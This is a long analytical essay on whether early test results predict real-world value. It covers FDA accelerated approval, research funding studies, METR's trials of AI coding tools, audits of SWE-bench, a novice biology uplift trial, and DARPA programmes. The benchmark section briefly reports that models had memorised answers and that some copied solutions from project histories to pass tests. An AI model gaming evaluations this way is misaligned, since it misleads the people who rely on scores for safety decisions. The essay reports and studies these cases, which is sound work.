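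Once the FDA converts a drug's accelerated approval to regular approval, it has much less leverage over the company. Edward Cliff, one of the paper's three authors, said in the American Association for Cancer Research article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that it then becomes harder to withdraw the drug or get further trials finished on time.

These counts treat every approval alike, although one very good drug may be worth more than a dozen useless ones. Naci and colleagues tried to account for this by combining trial results with insurance claims for 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020. They estimated what happened to about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who received the drugs early. Of these people, 45% took a drug for a use in which it was eventually shown to extend life, and about 17% took one for a use that the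 FDA later withdrew.

Even so, early access added an estimated 76,000 life-years by the end of 2022. Three of the 90 approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of that gain. The other 87 together produced about 24,000 life-years, and four of the 90 shortened lives on average. The extra cost to Medicare was about $20.1 billion, an average of $263,000 per life-year, with a range from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

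Some of these numbers depend on judgement calls. When a claim could have been for any of several uses of a drug, Naci and colleagues assigned it to one with a proven survival benefit, which favours the programme. When a drug had no survival data, they assumed it added no survival benefit, which counts against the programme. They reran the model under other assumptions and say the findings held up.

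These 76,000 life-years and the 890,000 from Budish and colleagues are estimates of different things, so it would be a mistake to subtract one from the other or treat one as a correction of the other. Budish and colleagues estimated the value of research that might have happened if trials had been quicker. Naci and colleagues counted only people who got existing drugs sooner, and left out any drug that a company would never have developed without the faster route. The Budish estimate doesn't account for surrogates that lead researchers to develop drugs that don't work.

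*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable assessment. It reports that patients with solid tumours did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than on existing treatments. The data come from ordinary medical care, where doctors choose who gets new drugs, so some of the difference may arise because healthier patients received them. Several of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs.

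Delay is the programme's most persistent weakness, and it is longest for the least useful drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) reports that drugs whose confirmatory trials showed a survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years to reach full approval, compared with 3.70 years for those without one. Naci and colleagues found the same pattern in breast cancer, where drugs with no survival benefit spent an average of 36 months in the provisional stage, compared with 16 months for drugs with one. Patients therefore spent longer taking the drugs that did not extend their lives. The company can sell the drug in the meantime, so it has little reason to hurry a trial it expects to fail.

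Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal for failed FDA approvals fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period they studied. HealthDay (2024) reported that Congress has since made withdrawal easier. A 2022 law also lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants the approval, while the company still depends on the agency's decision.

### Independent directors

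A company's board can change what its researchers attempt. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ then required listed companies to have a majority of outside directors, people who do not work for the company. Many companies already had such a majority, so economists could compare how innovation changed at those companies with how it changed at companies that had to alter their boards.

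Lu and Wang (2018), in *Managerial conservatism, board independence and corporate innovation*, found that greater board independence led to more innovation. Gu and Zhang (2017) also reported that patents and citations per patent increased after the Act. Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, agree that companies patented more and received more citations in total. But they also found that companies with newly independent boards moved towards crowded fields and technologies they already knew. The extra citations came mostly from moderately cited patents, while the numbers of highly cited and uncited patents did not change significantly.

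To see how these results fit together, suppose a company files 20 patents a year, of which 4 get no citations, 14 get 10 each and 2 are breakthroughs with 100 each. After its board becomes independent, it files 6 more patents a year that get 10 citations each. It now has 30% more patents and 18% more citations, so an economist counting either would say that innovation had risen. But it still makes only two breakthroughs a year, and they are a smaller share of its patents.

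The other part of the explanation is the type of company that responded. Lu and Wang found the effect mainly in large companies outside technical industries that had more debt and less competition. Managers at these companies are more likely to be too cautious, and independent boards gave them more stock options, which pay off if a risk succeeds. An overly cautious company that starts doing ordinary research becomes more innovative, even if none of that research is very original.

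Neither result is strong evidence of what directors asked for. The Act also changed auditing and financial controls, so companies that altered their boards may have been adapting to other new rules at the same time. Companies that lacked an independent majority in 2002 probably also differed from the rest in ways that affected their research.

### Grants, specifications and stock listings

Patient funding seems to add to both ends of the distribution, whereas independent boards add to the middle. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Hughes appoints scientists for five years, reviews them leniently the first time and lets them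 change direction. NIH grants are usually shorter and tied to a project with preset aims.

After their appointment, the Hughes scientists published about 40% more papers than the comparison predicted, and nearly twice as many among the 1% most cited. They also published about a third more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. Both increases are what one would expect from people trying new things, and the subjects of their papers also shifted. Manso's model of exploration predicts this pattern, although Manso also co-wrote the study.

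The Hughes study is the weakest of these studies as a natural experiment, because Hughes chooses its scientists carefully. Azoulay and colleagues drew the comparison group from winners of prestigious early-career awards and adjusted for their publication records, but a good selection committee may notice promise that those records don't show. Hughes also funds its scientists generously, so some of the effect could come from the size of the budget.

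The US Air Force's small-business research programme offers a cleaner test of what happens when a funder says exactly what it wants. The programme traditionally published detailed topics and invited companies to bid. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything the Air Force might use. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly lost. Winning is nearly random close to the cut-off, so later differences between the two groups can reasonably be attributed to the award.

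Winning an open award made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to later sell its technology to the military. Winning a conventional award had neither effect, but made the company more likely to win further small-business grants. The Air Force wanted technology it could use, and got more of it by letting companies choose the product. Luck separated winners from losers near the cut-off, but it did not determine which companies entered which competition. The open topics attracted younger companies with fewer ties to the military. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness matters even after accounting for these differences, but this evidence is less secure than the comparison of winners and losers.

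Shareholders can be demanding funders too. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein studied companies that had applied to list on a stock market. Some withdrew, often because share prices had fallen in the weeks after they applied. Because a market fall has little to do with the quality of any one company's research, Bernstein could use it to separate the effect of listing from existing differences between the companies that listed and those that withdrew. Listed companies produced as many patents as before, but the average quality of those patents, judged by citations, fell by about 40% relative to companies that stayed private. Many inventors left, those who stayed did less valuable work, and the companies bought more inventions from outside.

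Bernstein's result looks like short-termism, although Budish and colleagues point out that he had no direct measure of commercialisation lags. Inventors whose shares have just made them rich may leave for reasons unrelated to what the new shareholders want.

### What carries over to AI

Patents matter much less for an AI model than for a drug, so the patent half of the explanation for the missing cancer trials probably doesn't apply to AI. But a lead over competitors can work like a patent. Six months of testing takes 25% of a two-year lead, while a three-year drug trial takes 15% of a 20-year patent, so the pressure to stop testing early could be just as strong. However, the estimate of 7% to 23% more research for each year saved comes from patented drugs, and there is no good reason to expect the same range in software.

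The blood cancer result is more promising. A trusted early measure drew research towards patients whom companies would otherwise have neglected, and a trusted early measure of some kind of AI safety might draw research towards neglected safety problems. Such a measure would be hard to make trustworthy, because an AI developer can often raise a benchmark score without making the system any safer, whereas a leukaemia patient in remission is already close to the outcome that matters.

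Somebody also has to pay to find out whether the measure works. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, linked blood pressure and cholesterol to heart disease. Budish and colleagues note that when a company funds such work, most of the benefit goes to other companies. The same is true of a study that checks whether a safety benchmark predicts harm in use.

Accelerated approval is in some ways easier to run in AI than in medicine. A developer can collect results from ordinary use within weeks, and it can withdraw a model in a day if the model runs on the developer's own machines, but not once people have downloaded it. The FDA's experience suggests setting the confirmatory test, its deadline and the penalty for failing it before release, because afterwards the company is earning money and has less reason to look for problems.

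The justification for early access is much weaker for AI systems than for drugs. A patient with advanced cancer may have no good alternative, and she accepts the risk of an unproven drug for herself. Most users of an AI system could wait a few months for a better-tested one, and some of the people the early version might harm will never have used it.

The evidence on boards is the hardest to apply to AI research. Lu and Wang found their effect mainly in companies that face little competition and do little technical work, and leading AI companies are nearly the opposite. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, because much of it is published in papers or kept as private code. Independent directors might still push an AI laboratory towards familiar work that produces steady results, as Balsmeier and colleagues found elsewhere, but this is still a guess.

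The findings on grants are more likely to apply to AI research, since they concern how researchers respond to the threat of losing their funding. The right length of grant may well differ, though. Five years gives a biologist time for one or two ambitious projects, while an AI researcher might learn within months that an idea has failed. Failure can also cost far more in AI if discovering it takes a large training run, and a funder who would forgive a biologist's bad year may not forgive that expense.

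The Air Force study is probably the closest match, because its companies were selling new technology to a funder that wanted to use it. But its measures of success were investment and military sales, which show that somebody wanted the product, but not that anyone had tested it well enough to know whether it was safe.

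## Trials of whether benchmark results carry over to use

Funders who discount benchmark scores assume that a system can score well and still disappoint in use. Evidence about drugs and research grants can't settle whether they are right about AI, but since 2025 researchers have run several trials and field studies that address the question directly. Most concern programming, where AI tools are common and online records show what programmers did with them, and one took place in a biology laboratory.

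### Experienced programmers with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do real work on open-source projects. The programmers had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

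Over 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine learning researchers. A funder who relied on the experts' forecasts or the programmers' own estimates would have wrongly concluded that AI sped up the work.

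Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that AI added little. The projects were large and complex, and much of what mattered about them was not written down. The AI was also unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that AI might well have sped up work on small new projects. In a later post, METR (2025) called people's poor estimates of their own speedup a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

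METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning programmers (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). In its February update, METR (2026) described these figures as unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The trial therefore left out the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured.

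Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial showed how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed and said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

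### Passing the tests and passing review

When METR ran its first trial, the best models could complete about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help. This benchmark contains 500 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. A model receives a problem's description and the project's code, and writes a change to fix the problem. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the change works. Epoch AI describes the tasks as mostly simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

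On a real project, a change must also satisfy a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

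Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than on the benchmark. Some rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke another part of the project or failed to fix the bug.

Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after getting comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, so the result doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Funders also can't use it to discount future scores by a fixed amount. The gap between test pass rates and reviewers' approval rates seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but that trend was much weaker when METR included only models that were the best when released.

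### Audits of two coding benchmarks

The maintainers' review assumed that the tests were mostly sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. The company chose those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't specify.

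The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble solving, so it is weak evidence about the rest. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all the others are sound, an excellent model that had never seen the answers might score no more than about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Models had seen some of the benchmark's answers. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and got each to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

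OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, after auditing SWE-bench Pro too. It decided on the audit after the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks for closer review. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

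If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. For some of those, the tests were so incomplete that a partial fix would pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

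OpenAI has a commercial interest in blaming the tests when its models fail them, although it also published evidence that its own model had seen the answers. Of the faults it found, overly strict tests lower a model's score, while leaked answers and incomplete tests raise it. Nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger. Investors have more reason to worry about a score that is too high, but one that is too low is worse for someone deciding whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI uses evaluations of this kind in its safety decisions.

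### From more code to more software

A coding benchmark checks whether a change passes its tests, but a company still has to review the change, combine it with others and release a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains after these later stages. They followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and used Microsoft's records to help determine when each started using AI tools. They compared each programmer with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

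The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
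| Releases (packaged versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, *A*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If both count equally, the output of a stage is

Output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

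If *A* and *H* both start at 1, doubling *A* while people work no harder raises output by 21%, and making *A* unlimited raises it by only 26%. Under these assumptions, an AI system that wrote perfect code instantly would still add little to the output of a company that reviewed and released software at the old pace.

Releases are also only a proxy for usefulness. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be. Similarly, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US, but that this has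 raised programmers' online code contributions by only 3.6%.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active programmer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

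AI probably caused only part of this. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for company-wide changes. Their main estimate was that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two methods that used only people who had not yet adopted AI as controls gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The programmers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and the company did not limit AI spending, so other companies would probably see smaller gains.

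The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to raise the number their boss was counting. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But review, which the target didn't measure, got thinner. The load on each reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that figure would miss defects that take years to cause trouble.

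The company's results also help explain METR's slowdown. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the code begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. The projects in METR's first trial were ten years old on average.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading AI models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has raised fears that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores translate into success in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six could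 use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

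The interval includes the possibility that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.6, so the trial does not show that AI fails to help novices make viruses. In a group of 1,000 novices, an effect that large would mean about 172 successes instead of 66. The trial was too small to rule this out because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation suggests that detecting a doubling of the success rate with 80% probability would take between 500 and 600 people.

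A null result is evidence of safety only if the trial would probably have detected a dangerous effect. This one is evidence against very large effects on the average novice, but a board deciding whether to release a model could not conclude from it that the model is safe.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that it helps at all at 85.5%. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but they chose this analysis after the trial, and it covers single tasks rather than the whole sequence. The people with AI also got further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of them had succeeded than of the people without it.

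The users' inexperience may explain part of the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which a novice often can't. Models frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial used models available between June and August 2025. GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, funded the trial. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the trial's design.

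### How field results go out of date

A funder who insists on field evidence will usually be reading about a system that its developer has already replaced. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By October 2026, every model in it was more than a year old. METR published its first trial within weeks of collecting the last data, but a month later it was recruiting for a replacement trial. When it published the maintainers' reviews in March 2026, the newest model in the sample was from September 2025.

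Trials that compare people with and without AI also get harder to run as the tools improve. METR found that the people who benefit most from the tools are the least willing to give them up. It has considered shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. Assigning the tasks would stop participants from holding back the ones they want to use AI for, but it would make the trial more like a benchmark.

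A weak field result may also mean that people haven't learned to use the system yet. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by only about 12% when a programmer started using AI, and roughly doubled after nine months. A three-month trial would have measured only part of that increase. But heavy users may be more productive people, and the models improved over the same months, so the increase can't all be credited to learning. In METR's first trial, fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, but Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the programmers' first 30 to 50 hours with it.

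None of this justifies assuming that a newer model has closed the gap. Some of the causes were outside the models. If a company's reviewers are already overloaded, a model that writes better code may still leave them with more to read. A better model would help most if it also made review faster or reliably did some of it. Someone would have to check whether it did either.

### When an intermediate result is the better guide

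Like the robot simulators, a coding benchmark can overstate every system's ability and still rank the systems correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when a fault in the benchmark affects some models more than others. One model may have memorised more of the answers, for example, and METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models at code quality, which the tests don't measure. A funder comparing two systems should therefore care more about whether the gap between test results and performance in use is similar for both than about how large it is.

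Intermediate results can also show progress before it reaches users. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly moved. But many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. The next model in METR's sample from the same company, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly on code quality. A funder who looked only at acceptance might have given up on the work after Opus 4, just before this improvement. The steps that Hong and colleagues tracked were similarly useful, because they showed differences between the two groups that the few complete successes could not.

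For some safety questions, a test of the model alone is the better starting point. A developer learns little about what a skilled and determined person could do with a model by watching undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI. Experts can instead test the model directly before release and try hard to get the most out of it. A high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, but waiting for proof from actual use could mean waiting until someone has used it to cause harm. It makes sense to take precautions based on the score and relax them if better evidence shows they are unnecessary. A low score is reassuring only if the test is sound and the testers tried hard.

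Field evidence is most justified when the funder is paying for the effect itself, such as faster programming or more software that people use. Benchmarks were a poor guide to both, and so were the opinions of users and experts. Where a full trial would take too long, a blind review like METR's is a reasonable compromise. It tests the work against the standards of the people who would have to maintain it, and doesn't require anyone to work without AI. A funder could make a milestone depend on such a review, using tasks the developer has not seen, and repeat it for each major model.

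## Public AI programmes that moved from test results to field use

Milestones give researchers a target and, in principle, help funders decide when to keep paying. Public agencies have set them for AI since the early 1970s, and the histories of their programmes show what the agencies did when the results arrived. Much of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves or from researchers they paid, so it is fairly reliable on what they built and decided but less reliable on whether they decided well.

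### A speech programme that met its target and lost its funding

In 1971, Lawrence Roberts, who ran the DARPA office that funded computing research, wanted a system that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against the project. The goal shrank after Roberts's own advisers, including the AI pioneer Allen Newell and former office head J.C.R. Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to the Speech Understanding Research programme and intended to fund five more.

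In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the defence department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use. DARPA's managers then had to justify AI projects by their immediate value to the armed forces. The agency kept funding the main universities but asked them for more interim reports and more tangible results.

Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* compares the written target with the performance of the Harpy system, which his group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in September 1976.

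| | Target | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many | Men and women whose voices it had learned |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About a tenth of that |

Harpy depended on its designers knowing in advance what a user might say. They stored every sentence the task allowed, with its possible pronunciations, in one large network. As the system processed a recording, it followed several paths through the network at once. At each step it kept only the best path and those that scored close to it, which saved a great deal of computing.

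Reddy called the programme one of the few in AI to meet a five-year prediction on time and within budget. Lea also judged, in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, that Harpy had substantially met the goals. Lea was helping to lead a review of the $15 million programme for the armed services. Neither man was neutral, because Reddy's group had built Harpy and Lea had worked on the programme for one of its contractors.

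The target left out a good deal. Harpy used templates of each speaker's voice, and its grammar was narrow. In a separate test on strings of spoken digits, its error rate was 2% with personal templates and 7% with general ones, rising to 11% over a telephone. Reddy acknowledged that Harpy's design needed too much memory to extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, the size Roberts had originally asked for, but he thought his group could get round this.

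Lea also listed as open questions whether the systems could cope with background noise, unfamiliar dialects or a speaker they had hardly been trained on, whether they could run in real time on a moderately sized computer, and whether they could do real military tasks. Harpy handled requests to retrieve documents. A team could meet the whole target without showing that its system would be useful to anyone in the armed forces.

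The target also favoured narrow designs. Carnegie Mellon's other main system, Hearsay-II, was meant to handle sentences that broke a fixed grammar's rules. It misunderstood 16% of sentences with Harpy's simple grammar and 26% with a richer one, and ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy. Teams at two companies, Bolt Beranek and Newman and the System Development Corporation, tried to handle more of ordinary English. Lea thought that, because of this ambition, their systems were not tested and refined enough to reach the required accuracy. He also wrote that the teams left some of their scientific results out of the final systems in the rush to finish a working system. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when a funder rewards only what it can measure.

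DARPA ended the programme without the second five years. According to the National Research Council, part of the trouble was that nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. The contractors had also tested their systems on different tasks, so it was hard to compare 50% accuracy on a hard task with 95% on an easy one. Licklider later gave a simpler explanation, that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". If he was right, DARPA judged the five years of work by a requirement that was not in the written goal.

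DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, but other funders continued to support it. *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) describes more than a dozen government agencies supporting voice systems in the year after Harpy's demonstration. Total funding from government and industry was rising, though it seemed to be moving from basic research towards engineering.

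When DARPA came back, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand and repeated them every year with shared material. The best methods spread quickly between laboratories and into products. The National Research Council adds that the annual tests may have narrowed the range of approaches that people tried.

The programme's most commercially valuable idea came from a system that would probably have missed the target by a wide margin. In 1974, James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, demonstrated Dragon, which treated speech recognition as a problem of probabilities instead of giving the computer rules about English. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, the university's earlier system, but it was 5 to 10 times slower. Harpy's designers borrowed Dragon's network and left out its probabilities. Baker and his wife Janet founded Dragon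 Systems in 1982, and in 1997 the company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The program was the leading commercial product when the National Research Council wrote its history.

Slow computers were probably a larger cause of the 21-year wait after Harpy than the end of DARPA funding. After leaving Carnegie Mellon, the Bakers worked at IBM on a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence. They started work on their dictation product in late 1993, when they saw that desktop machines would soon be fast enough. Another five years of DARPA money might have led to better methods, but it could not have provided the faster desktop machines needed to run them.

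### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

DARPA brought forward the real-world tests in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019. The programme's long-term aim was for a pilot to manage a wider battle while AI flew the aircraft in close combat. In August 2020, DARPA held a contest in which AI systems flew simulated F-16s against one another, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

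In early December 2022, four teams loaded their AI software into an F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that the original plan included a phase with smaller aircraft. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that skipping this phase had saved a year or more. A small aircraft would have been cheaper to lose, but some of what the teams learned from it might not have applied to an F-16.

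They could skip the phase because they used the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. A safety pilot flew on board and could take over if the software did something dangerous. The fast move to real flight depended on earlier spending on a safe test aircraft, including several million dollars that the Air Force Research Laboratory had put towards modifying the jet.

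Hefron reported no major problems on the first flights, but said the teams had found some differences from the simulated results, as he would expect. DARPA didn't publicly describe these differences, so outsiders can't tell how large or important the simulator's errors were. The flights were real, but the aircraft's opponents and weapons were still simulated. This is a sensible way to trace errors, because if the software behaves differently in flight, the opponent's behaviour is less likely to be the reason.

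The following year, the X-62A flew against real opponents, F-16s with human pilots, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The teams started with defensive manoeuvres and moved to attacks only after those had gone safely. In the nose-to-nose engagements, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

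Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 per flight. Kohler doesn't say how many of these changes corrected something the simulator had got wrong, and some may have added new abilities. But the rate shows that the teams could use results from real flights to revise the software and fly again, which is much harder once a system is in service.

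The safeguards were the main reason this pace was acceptable. Aviation authorities had long kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems because the risk was high and there was no independent control. On the X-62A, safety pilots provided that control and could disconnect the AI at any time, though they never had to during the dogfights.

This record is encouraging, but 21 flights are a small sample. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, having no takeovers would rule out, with 95% confidence, only takeover rates above about 13% per flight. The calculation also assumes that the same system flew each time, but the teams were rewriting it as they went. Kohler also does not report who won the dogfights.

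A safety pilot also makes a test safe without showing that the system would be safe alone. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes a sequence in which developers work in a digital environment, explore new behaviour on the X-62A, and then use uncrewed aircraft for final validation. Because nobody on board an uncrewed aircraft can take over, the evidence from the X-62A would by then have to cover the rare situations in which a pilot would have intervened. A short programme is least likely to encounter those situations.

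Another question was whether pilots would rely sensibly on the software, since a pilot who keeps watching the AI can't manage the rest of the battle. Air Force test pilots flew in L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded their physical responses. The recordings gave researchers clues about how far the pilots trusted the AI, which they couldn't learn from a simulated victory over another program.

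By April 2024, the Test Pilot School and DARPA planned to use the lessons from the flights in later weapons programmes, and the X-62A was to remain available for research. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting had been a problem to work on and that the lessons applied to other tasks an autonomous aircraft might perform. The flights moved the research closer to use, but they were still closely supervised tests of experimental software.

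Pressure for real results gave DARPA's programme better evidence, sooner than planned. Mistakes could do only limited harm because a human safety pilot could take control within moments. A language model released to millions of people has no equivalent safeguard, and its developer may not learn of a failure until long after it happens. A funder who wants to copy DARPA's schedule should first look for a comparable safeguard.

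### A British safety programme changes course

In 2025, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder, cancelled a large award in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme before work began. The original plan was to contain a powerful AI system in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems for jobs such as running an energy network. These narrower systems would come with mathematical guarantees that they were safe in the setting where they were used.

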